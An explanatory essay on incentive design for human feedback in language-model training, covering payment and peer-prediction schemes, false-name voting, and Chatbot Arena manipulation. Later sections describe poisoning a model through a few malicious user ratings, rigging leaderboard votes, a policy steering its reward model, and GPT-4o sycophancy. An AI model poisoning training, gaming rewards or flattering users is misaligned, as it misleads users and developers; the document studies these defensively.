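A developer can pay annotators or give some of their labels more weight, but whether this makes them honest depends on what they want. An annotator who cares what the model becomes may lie to steer it, so the developer could charge her for steering it. An annotator who wants her pay for as little effort as possible has no reason to read the answers before choosing one unless accuracy earns her more. An annotator who wants influence will report whatever gets her labels more weight in later rounds, so honest reports have to get the most weight.

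### Charging for influence over the model

Sun and colleagues study groups that share one language model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports how many members it has and a reward model, whose scores can't be negative. A group's value for a policy is its number of members times the average score of the policy's answers. The provider trains the policy that maximizes

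total reported value − penalty for moving away from the original model.

Without charges, a group can usually gain by lying. If it gives every answer a positive score but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating its score for the answer it likes least.

The remedy is a VCG charge with one change. Write A(θ) for the value that the other groups report for model θ, minus the penalty. A group pays

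A(model trained without it) − A(model trained with it).

The penalty has to be part of A because the provider maximizes total value minus the penalty. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the ordinary VCG mechanism.

Suppose a model can give two answers, *a* and *b*, and starts out equally likely to give either. Two groups have one member each. The first values *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, and the second values *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

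| First group's reported size | Chance of *a* | Charge | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Overstating its size gets the first group a much better model, but the charge rises by more than the model's value does.

Sun and colleagues also prove that an honest group never ends up with negative utility. It also does at least as well as it would by staying out and using the model trained for the others, which would be worth 0.27 to the first group here. But training can still leave a group worse off than before. In this example, both groups pay 0.12 for a policy identical to the original model, which was already worth 0.50 to each of them.

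In practice, the provider can only estimate the groups' reward models. If the estimates are never wrong by more than ε, a group with *w* members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. A group of five could gain at most 0.1 if the errors were no larger than 0.01. This limit holds only if the error stays within ε on every possible answer, but a reward model fitted to a sample of comparisons may be far off on unusual answers.

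Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, using pairs of groups with different goals, such as harmless or humorous answers. They trained one model for each goal, blended the two in various proportions, and used the mechanism to choose among the blends. Without charges, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. With charges, honest reporting gave the highest utility in every case.

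They also calculated results for three groups, with 4, 5 and 3 members, that wanted helpful, harmless and humorous answers. The table shows what happens when the group of four misreports its size:

| Reported size | Value of the model to the group | Charge | Its utility | Total value for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
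| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The group gets the model it likes best by claiming twelve members, but it has to pay for everything the other two lose. The researchers generated all these reports by formula, so the results don't show whether real groups would understand the charges or respond to them.

### Who would pay?

Hospitals that already share the cost of training could add such charges to the bill. Annotators, however, are paid by developers, so a developer could deduct the charge from a fixed fee. The fee would not change an annotator's incentives, because it does not depend on what she reports. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common penalties including the one above, a designer can alter the charges only by adding amounts that are likewise independent of the annotator's own report, as with Groves payments.

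But the charges would be hard to calculate. Each annotator would have to put a money value on the model's possible answers. To see what difference each annotator made, the developer would also have to train another model without her, which would mean a thousand extra training runs for a thousand annotators.

Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use versions of the model saved during the main training run as the comparison models. This needs no extra training, but it weakens the guarantee because a group's report also affects the saved versions. Alternatively, the provider can train separate comparison models only briefly. This preserves the guarantee, but some charges may be negative, which means the provider has to pay those groups.

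Even with exact charges, most annotators in a large pool would owe almost nothing, because one person's labels hardly change the model. An annotator whose labels changed it a lot could owe more than her fee and lose money by working.

### Paying for accuracy

Most annotators probably care more about their pay than about the model. A developer can check the work of employees with golden questions, whose answers it already knows. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers chatbot users who occasionally choose between two answers to their own questions. Golden questions don't work for these users because the developer doesn't control what they ask.

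Cai and Li instead take the two answers from models of different strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70 per cent of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random. However, a user with unusual tastes can look equally careless. Filtering also changed the results in a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, where removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

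Filtering removes careless labels but doesn't give anyone a reason to take care. A scoring rule can provide that reason when the outcome eventually becomes known, by paying an expert according to her forecast and the outcome. As Boutilier (2011) explains in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the rule is proper if an honest forecast maximizes her average payment whatever she believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less on average.

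Suppose an annotator has to say how likely it is that a piece of code works, and the developer will test it later. Let *x* be 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r* be her reported probability. The quadratic rule pays

1 − (x − r)².

If her true belief is *p*, her average payment is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it lowers her average earnings unless *r* = *p*, so the rule is strictly proper. If her belief is 0.7, she earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1.

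Many natural rules fail this test. If the developer paid 1 − |x − r|, the annotator would expect to earn 0.58 by reporting her true belief of 0.7, and 0.70 by reporting 1. Absolute error kept people honest in the earlier regression problem, where each person knew her true label and wanted the prediction close to it, but the annotator is uncertain and wants the payment.

A scoring rule can also reward effort. An annotator who doesn't read the code and reports 0.5 scores 0.75. If reading it would make her 90 per cent sure either way, she would score 0.91 on average. If she would want at least 50p for the effort of reading, the developer has to pay a little over £3 per point to make reading worthwhile.

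### When nobody can check the answer

There is often no way to check whether an annotator was right. For such cases, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which scores an annotator's answers against another annotator's.

Paying annotators just for agreeing with each other would not make them honest. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers are good, and careful annotators judge each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time. If Ann thinks an answer is bad, there is still a 62 per cent chance that Ben will call it good, because most answers are. She would therefore be more likely to get paid if she called it good too.

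In peer prediction, Ann reports only "good" or "bad", and the system works out what an honest annotator with that opinion would expect Ben to say. It then applies a proper scoring rule to this forecast:

| Ann's report | Implied chance that Ben says "good" | Her average payment if she thinks the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Bad | 0.62 | 0.763 |

If Ben is honest, Ann should be too, so honesty is an equilibrium. In an earlier version of the idea, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget by charging each participant's payment to another participant, but never to the one whose report was used to score it. If Ben had to pay for Ann's successful forecasts of his reports, he would have a reason to be unpredictable.

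Peer prediction has two weaknesses. The designer has to know the probabilities behind the forecasts, and honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If Ann and Ben both call every answer good without reading it, each earns 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 if they are honest.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the probabilities. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted, and the score for an answer is

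log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. If 30 per cent of annotators call a joke offensive but the average prediction was 20 per cent, that answer scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. The majority's answer, with a share of 70 per cent against a predicted 80, scores about −0.13.

This removes the incentive to side with the majority. Someone who finds the joke offensive takes her reaction as evidence that others do too, so she expects that view to be more common than people in general predict. The argument assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about the population and that those beliefs diverge only because of their own opinions.

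If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted, so it scores zero. But if all respondents swapped "good" and "bad" in both their answers and their predictions, they would score the same as if they had been honest.

#### Comparing reports across tasks

Later mechanisms also use annotators' reports on other tasks. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that this often gives stronger guarantees or requires fewer assumptions. The first such mechanism, by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, rewards agreement on the same task and subtracts agreement between reports on different tasks. If Ann and Ben always say "good", they agree on every shared task and every pair of different tasks, so they earn nothing. If they are honest, they agree on 68 per cent of shared tasks and 62 per cent of pairs of different tasks,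 so each earns about 0.06.

With two possible reports, the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. For more than two, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduces Correlated Agreement, which rewards pairs of reports that occur together more often than chance would predict. Two annotators can therefore be rewarded when one gives four stars and the other gives five. No equilibrium pays more than honesty, and annotators who don't look at the task always earn less.

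*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) uses a stricter standard. Honesty must maximize an annotator's average payment whatever strategies the others use, and if the others are honest, it must also pay more than reporting without looking at the task. A flat wage meets only the first requirement, because annotators earn the same whether they report honestly, lie or don't look. One way to meet both is to pay Ann according to the mutual information between her reports and Ben's, meaning how much hers help to predict his. She can't increase this by distorting what she saw, because distortion can't add information about his reports. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) shows that a fixed number of tasks is enough for such a guarantee.

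These guarantees cover only the judgement the designer had in mind. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers, and each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, annotators who judge quality correctly 80 per cent of the time earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If they all choose the longer answer instead, they always agree on shared tasks and earn more, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

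Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer earns a higher score if it helps another model, acting as an expert, predict what other participants answered. Researchers can use the score both to evaluate models and to train them.

### When the stake is larger than the payment

Scoring rules and peer prediction assume that people care only about their payment. Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain is too high. The forecaster gets a kickback if the ceremony moves to a banquet hall, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

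Suppose the mayor moves it when the forecast reaches 0.5, and she pays the forecaster £100 times the quadratic score. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.4, reporting 0.5 costs him £100 × 0.1², or £1, on average. Any kickback above £1 makes the lie worthwhile. In general, with a payment scale of *k*, a threshold of *t* and a kickback of *b*, he gains by lying whenever his belief *p* is below the threshold and

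b > k(t − p)².

Raising *k* narrows the range of beliefs near the threshold for which lying is worthwhile, but never eliminates it. Halving the range takes four times the pay.

Boutilier proposes cancelling the forecaster's stake. If the mayor knows the size of the kickback, she can deduct it from his pay whenever she chooses the hall, so he has only the scoring rule to consider. If she knows it only roughly, he may still gain by lying. Boutilier derives limits on how much he can gain, how far he will depart from the truth, and how much worse her decision can become.

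The same calculation applies to annotators. In the peer-prediction example, calling a bad answer good reduces Ann's payment by 0.028 on average, or 28p if the developer multiplies the payments by £10. She will lie if the label's effect on the model is worth more than 28p to her. Each label changes the model so little that its effect won't be worth that much to most annotators, but it could be to someone whose employer would profit if the model recommended its products. To offset that annotator's stake, the developer would have to find out what it is, and the annotator has good reason to hide it.

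### Weighting by past accuracy

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who want influence. For example, drivers might tell a navigation service how likely it is that a road is congested. The service takes a weighted average of their reports and uses the results to fine-tune a language model. Road sensors later show whether the road was congested, and the service updates the weights. Each worker wants the highest total weight over all rounds.

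A badly chosen weight update rewards exaggeration. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a worker gets a weight of 1 if her report was within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the probability that the outcome will be 1 is 0.6, an honest report gives her an average weight of 0.3, but reporting 0.8 gives her 0.6.

Their own rule multiplies each worker's weight by

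1 − α × (average squared error),

where α is a small number that controls how quickly the weights change. This is the quadratic scoring rule with weight in place of money, so honesty maximizes a worker's expected weight. Hedge, a standard method in machine learning, multiplies the weight by exp(−η × squared error) instead, where η also sets the speed. The two formulas are nearly the same for small errors, but Hedge isn't proper. If η is 1, a worker who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.81.

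Hao and Duan's proof concerns a worker's absolute weight. But her influence on the average depends on her share of the total weight, and honesty may not exactly maximize that share.

#### Regret

Hao and Duan measure the cost of learning whom to trust by regret, which is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the best single worker in hindsight. With *N* workers and *T* rounds, they prove that regret under their rule is at most

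3√(T ln N / 2).

For five workers, this is at most 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 per round over 50,000.

The median keeps workers from gaining by exaggeration, but it doesn't give more weight to workers who have been more accurate. Regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*, even if everyone is honest. If one worker is always right and the other four always report 0.5, the median is 0.5 every time and regret grows by 0.25 per round.

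Expectation-maximization weighting has the same linear growth for a different reason. It estimates the truth from the reports themselves and gives more weight to workers whose reports are close to that estimate. Workers can therefore gain weight by siding with the majority, whether or not it is right.

In a simulation with five workers, Hao and Duan's rule gave the most accurate worker over 90 per cent of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could question only one worker per round, a variant of the rule chose the best worker nearly 80 per cent of the time after 2,500 rounds.

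They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to predict whether a radio channel was busy, using measurements from radio receivers as the workers' reports. Their rule had a higher win rate than all the alternatives, meaning the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original got wrong. The win rate ignores questions that only the original got right, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. No human annotators took part, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the rule.

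#### Questions with no later answer

The method depends on learning the truth afterwards, though it can tolerate some mistakes. If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the reports, a worker's best report differs from her true belief by at most ε. But no later measurement will show whether a chatbot should have refused a request or whether a blunt answer was better than a tactful one.

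A developer could treat its own judgement as the truth and weight annotators by how often they agree with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes choosing annotators in a similar way. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), agreeing with the designers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against a candidate. This approach makes sense if annotators are there to apply the developer's standards to more cases than the developer could label itself. But if they are there to report their own values, it rewards them for guessing the developer's values. Weighting them by agreement with the majority would reward them for guessing what other annotators think.

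A developer might instead get some protection by mixing in questions with known answers and basing the weights on those alone. This works for an annotator who wants weight for its own sake. But an annotator who wants to change the model's values could answer the factual questions honestly to build up her weight, then use it on the questions nobody can check.

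## What can be manipulated besides the report itself?

A person can sometimes change a group's decision without lying about her preferences. A proof of strategyproofness compares an agent's honest report with the other reports she could make and holds everything else fixed: each person reports once, the alternatives are already on the ballot, and the process ends when the rule picks a winner. But online, one person can open several accounts, and a company can enter several copies of its model in a ranking. When developers train a model in repeated rounds, its answers in one round become the alternatives that annotators compare in the next.

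### Voting under several names

A rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Most of the rules that remove the incentive to lie fail this test. If A is losing a majority vote by 2 to 3, one A-supporter with two extra accounts can win it by 4 to 3. If three agents with peaks at 3, 5 and 10 choose the median of their reported peaks, the agent at 3 can report three times and lower the result from 5 to 3. Random dictatorship draws one account at random and adopts its choice, so one of ten voters who opens ten more accounts raises her chance of being drawn from 10 to 55 per cent.

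Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out what remains possible when accounts are free. He considered rules that may use chance and that treat all votes alike and all alternatives alike. If such a rule is false-name-proof and never gives anyone a reason to stay away, it must work like this:

1. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random.
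2. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If every vote prefers the same one, that one wins. If not, a fair coin decides.

Extra accounts don't help an agent under this rule. If all the other votes agree with hers, she already gets her way, and if even one disagrees, adding votes can't remove the disagreement. But preferences barely affect the outcome. With two alternatives, a vote of 100 to 1 is decided by a coin toss. With ten, an alternative that everyone ranks first wins at most one time in five, because the draw usually leaves it out.

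Deterministic rules do no better. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a proof by Bu that if no voter can gain by submitting several votes, identical or different, then the rule is strategyproof and treats voters alike. With unrestricted rankings and at least three possible winners, no rule can do both, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships are strategyproof, and a dictatorship doesn't treat voters alike. When only two results are possible, some one-sided rules do prevent voters from gaining this way. For example, a club can let a single objection keep a candidate out, because a second objection from the same person adds nothing.

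A small cost per account changes the picture. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that an agent values her favourite's victory at 1 and pays *c* for each vote after her first. For two alternatives, they find the best false-name-proof rule. A unanimous choice wins for certain, and otherwise the leader wins with probability

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

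up to a maximum of 1. Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth buying. If *c* is 0.01, a lead of 50 votes is enough for certain victory. Large elections are rarely that close, so the rule almost always elects the majority's choice.

This result doesn't extend to coalitions, whose members can share the cost of a vote that benefits them all. Wagman and Conitzer also derive the best rule that is safe against coalitions. Under that rule, if *c* is 0.1 and a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the majority's choice wins only about 54 per cent of the time.

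### Leaderboards ranked by votes

Several public leaderboards rank language models by votes from anyone who visits. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model. A high rank can bring a company publicity and customers, so the company has a reason to want more votes than its models would get from honest voting.

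Hiding the models' names should make it hard to favour one of them. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that simple software could recognize a chosen model's answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then used past votes to simulate how many false ones it would take to move a model near the top:

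| Change in rank | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The last column is much larger because the attacker has to keep asking questions until the site happens to show the chosen model.

Votes on other models can also raise a model's rank, because that rank depends on its rivals' scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

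Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, compared several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models:

| What the manipulator adds | Most places gained |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 strategic votes | 20 |
| Up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suit the model | 15 |
| Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 |
| Copies and selected prompts together | 45 |

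These are the largest gains for any model, and some models moved only a place or two. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of rivals with slightly higher scores. This may be one reason studies differ so much in their estimates of the votes needed.

The manipulation in the second row can work even when every vote is honest, so a strategyproof way of combining votes would not prevent it. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well.

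More votes make a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grows only about linearly with the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the same methods would take far more effort there.

When Huang and colleagues approached Chatbot Arena, it already limited how fast users could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users. It then began adding logins and further bot checks. The researchers' analysis suggests that these defences make an attack much more expensive. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, and giving each type of prompt equal weight. Account checks and prompt weighting address separate problems, false votes and selected prompts respectively, so neither can replace the other.

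### Adding copies to the ballot

Candidates can change a result by deciding whether to stand, which social choice theorists call strategic candidacy. Under the Borda count, it can pay to enter a slightly worse copy of oneself. Take the five honest ballots from the first example, and add a candidate B′ whom every voter ranks just below B:

| Candidates | A | B | B′ | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
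| Original four | 11 | 10 | – | 6 | 3 | A |
| With B′ | 14 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 4 | B |

All five voters rank B above its copy, so B gains five points. Only three rank A above the copy, so A gains three and loses the election, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Under plurality, a copy is more likely to hurt the original, because it can take some of the original's first-place votes.

Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Kiribati, a Pacific state that uses the Borda count for some elections, where parties have gained from strategic nominations. Nauru instead gives a candidate 1 point for each first-place ranking, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on, and strategic nominations seem far less effective there.

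When Fleisig and colleagues built a similar weighting into the Bradley–Terry fit, the largest gain a model could get from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Nauru's points don't stop the copy from changing the winner in the table either. A wins by 3.33 to 3.25 without the copy, but B wins by 3.25 to 3 with it.

A company can also enter copies of its own model and hope that one gets lucky. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the live Arena in which one copy of a model ranked several places above another identical copy. This can happen easily because the top models are close together, with the first beating the 20th only 58 per cent of the time. If each copy takes part in 5,000 comparisons, chance typically moves its win rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and the best of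 five copies will average about 0.8 points above their true win rate. That is worth roughly two places if the top 20 are evenly spaced.

#### Near-duplicates in training data

Training data can contain copies that nobody added on purpose, because a language model often gives the same answer in different words. Suppose ten annotators compare a detailed answer, a short answer and a refusal. Seven prefer them in that order. The other three think the details are dangerous and prefer the short answer, then the refusal, then the detailed answer. Now add a second refusal that says the same thing, so that annotators split evenly between the two refusals:

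| Answer | Points, one refusal | Fitted score | Points, two refusals | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 14 | 1.82 | 21 | 1.61 |
| Short | 13 | 1.66 | 23 | 1.87 |
| Refusal (each) | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The short answer now gets the highest reward, even though seven of the ten annotators still prefer the detailed one. Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count here, and all ten annotators rank the short answer above a refusal, so each new refusal adds ten points to the short answer's count and only seven to the detailed answer's.

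According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an answer barely changes the rewards of existing answers, and the near-copy gets nearly the same reward as the original. Standard Bradley–Terry training lacks this property.

Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer, so two near-copies split one share. If the three original answers in the example have equal weight, each of the two refusals now counts half. The detailed answer again has 7 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 14 points, the short one has 3 + 5 + 5 = 13, and the fitted scores return to their original values.

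The method needs a measure of distance between answers, and its guarantee holds only if annotators' preferences change gradually with that distance. "This is safe" and "This is not safe" differ by one word but mean opposite things, so a measure based on wording would place them close together. Halpern and colleagues note that developers must decide which answers count as close, though they no longer have to find duplicates.

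Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their direct comparisons with any other policy's answers. In the example, it would always choose the detailed answer, which beats each of the others by 7 to 3. Exact copies never affect such a policy, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however similar they are.

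### When the model supplies the next comparisons

Developers often train a model in rounds, refitting the reward model each time to comparisons of the current model's answers. Even if a rule makes honesty best in any single round, it may not make honesty best over several. An annotator might lie now to influence which answers the model produces later, just as the first voter in the earlier series of majority votes gained by changing which option faced *c*.

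Repeated training can also go wrong when every annotator is honest. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Let θ be the policy's parameters, and φ\*(θ) the parameters of the reward model that best fits people's judgements of that policy's answers. Training tries to maximize J(θ, φ), the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Since φ\* depends on θ, the full effect of changing the policy is

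∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ).

Standard training uses only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. The second term, called the steering term, measures how the policy's answers change the next reward model and therefore the policy's later scores.

The simplest version of the correction assumes numerical ratings and considers only how an answer affects its own score. It accounts for the fact that honest feedback will lower an inflated score. If the reward model gives an answer the score *r* and the answer's true value is *U*, the correction is proportional to −(r − U). Suppose one answer is worth 2 but scores 5, while another is worth 4 and scores 4. Standard training favours the first. If the correction is half the error, the first answer's score falls to 3.5 and the second answer now scores higher.

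Without this correction, training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. The developers then refit the reward model on those answers, which can reinforce its errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the corrected policy reached the best possible behaviour, while the uncorrected one approached it and then drifted away. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, so a larger one can also help.

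They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with another language model simulating the annotators. A third model judged the results on 817 questions. The corrected version beat the standard one in 440 comparisons and lost in 256, but it had an unfair advantage because it had access to the simulated annotator's true preferences when choosing answers. A version that instead estimated the errors from changes in the reward model won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

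The steering term doesn't protect people's interests by itself. In its exact form, it favours any answer that raises the policy's later scores, including one that leads the reward model to overrate the policy. The simplified correction avoids this by comparing an answer's score with its true value, but this depends on accurate feedback, and if annotators lied, the correction would pull the policy towards their lies.

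### Strategic annotators and saboteurs

Some companies train their models on ratings from ordinary users, who choose what to ask and which answers to approve but can't write the answers or edit the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show that one such user could still change what a model tells everyone else. They simulated the attack on open models with about seven billion parameters.

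In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 ratings supported false claims about an invented animal. Given a true and a false statement about the animal, the trained model chose the false one 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. Its results on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In another experiment, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose fake financial news from 34 to 73 per cent.

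The attack was weaker when the model answered freely. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, the model repeated the false claims about the animal in only 16 per cent of its answers. Getting it to write insecure code was easier, with a success rate of 60 per cent from 200 malicious ratings. The effect was also smaller under a second training method, and commercial systems may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

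None of these studies documents a case in which annotators misreported to steer a deployed model. The leaderboard attacks were simulations too, and Chatbot Arena stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback. But feedback can make a model flatter users without any misreporting, since many people sincerely like being flattered.

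How a developer should respond to false ratings depends on why people might send them. A strategyproof rule removes a strategic annotator's reason to lie, but it can't stop a saboteur who truly wants the model to spread a falsehood, just as it couldn't stop the voter from selling her vote. The developer has to limit the saboteur's influence instead.

Robust statistics offers estimates that a minority of bad data can't move far. If nine honest people give ratings between 40 and 60 and two saboteurs each report 1,000, the mean is above 200 but the median stays between 40 and 60.

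The median also discourages strategic lies, but many robust methods don't. Suppose five agents report their ideal points as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the rule drops the highest and lowest and averages the rest, which gives 6. If the agent at 4 reports 0 instead, the rule drops her 0 and the 10 and averages 2, 6 and 8, which gives 5.33. No single report can move this average far, but she still gains by lying because the result is closer to 4. Random dictatorship is strategyproof but not robust, since a saboteur's ballot decides the outcome whenever the rule draws it.

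Robust methods are therefore suitable when most of the reports on a question are honest and the rest could be anything. User feedback may not meet this condition even if nearly all users are honest. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share of the total, probably because ordinary feedback concerned other subjects and did little to counteract them. If only the saboteur asks about an invented animal, he supplies all the ratings on that question and can make their median whatever he wants. The developer would need other people to rate the same answers, and some assurance that the ratings didn't all come from the saboteur.
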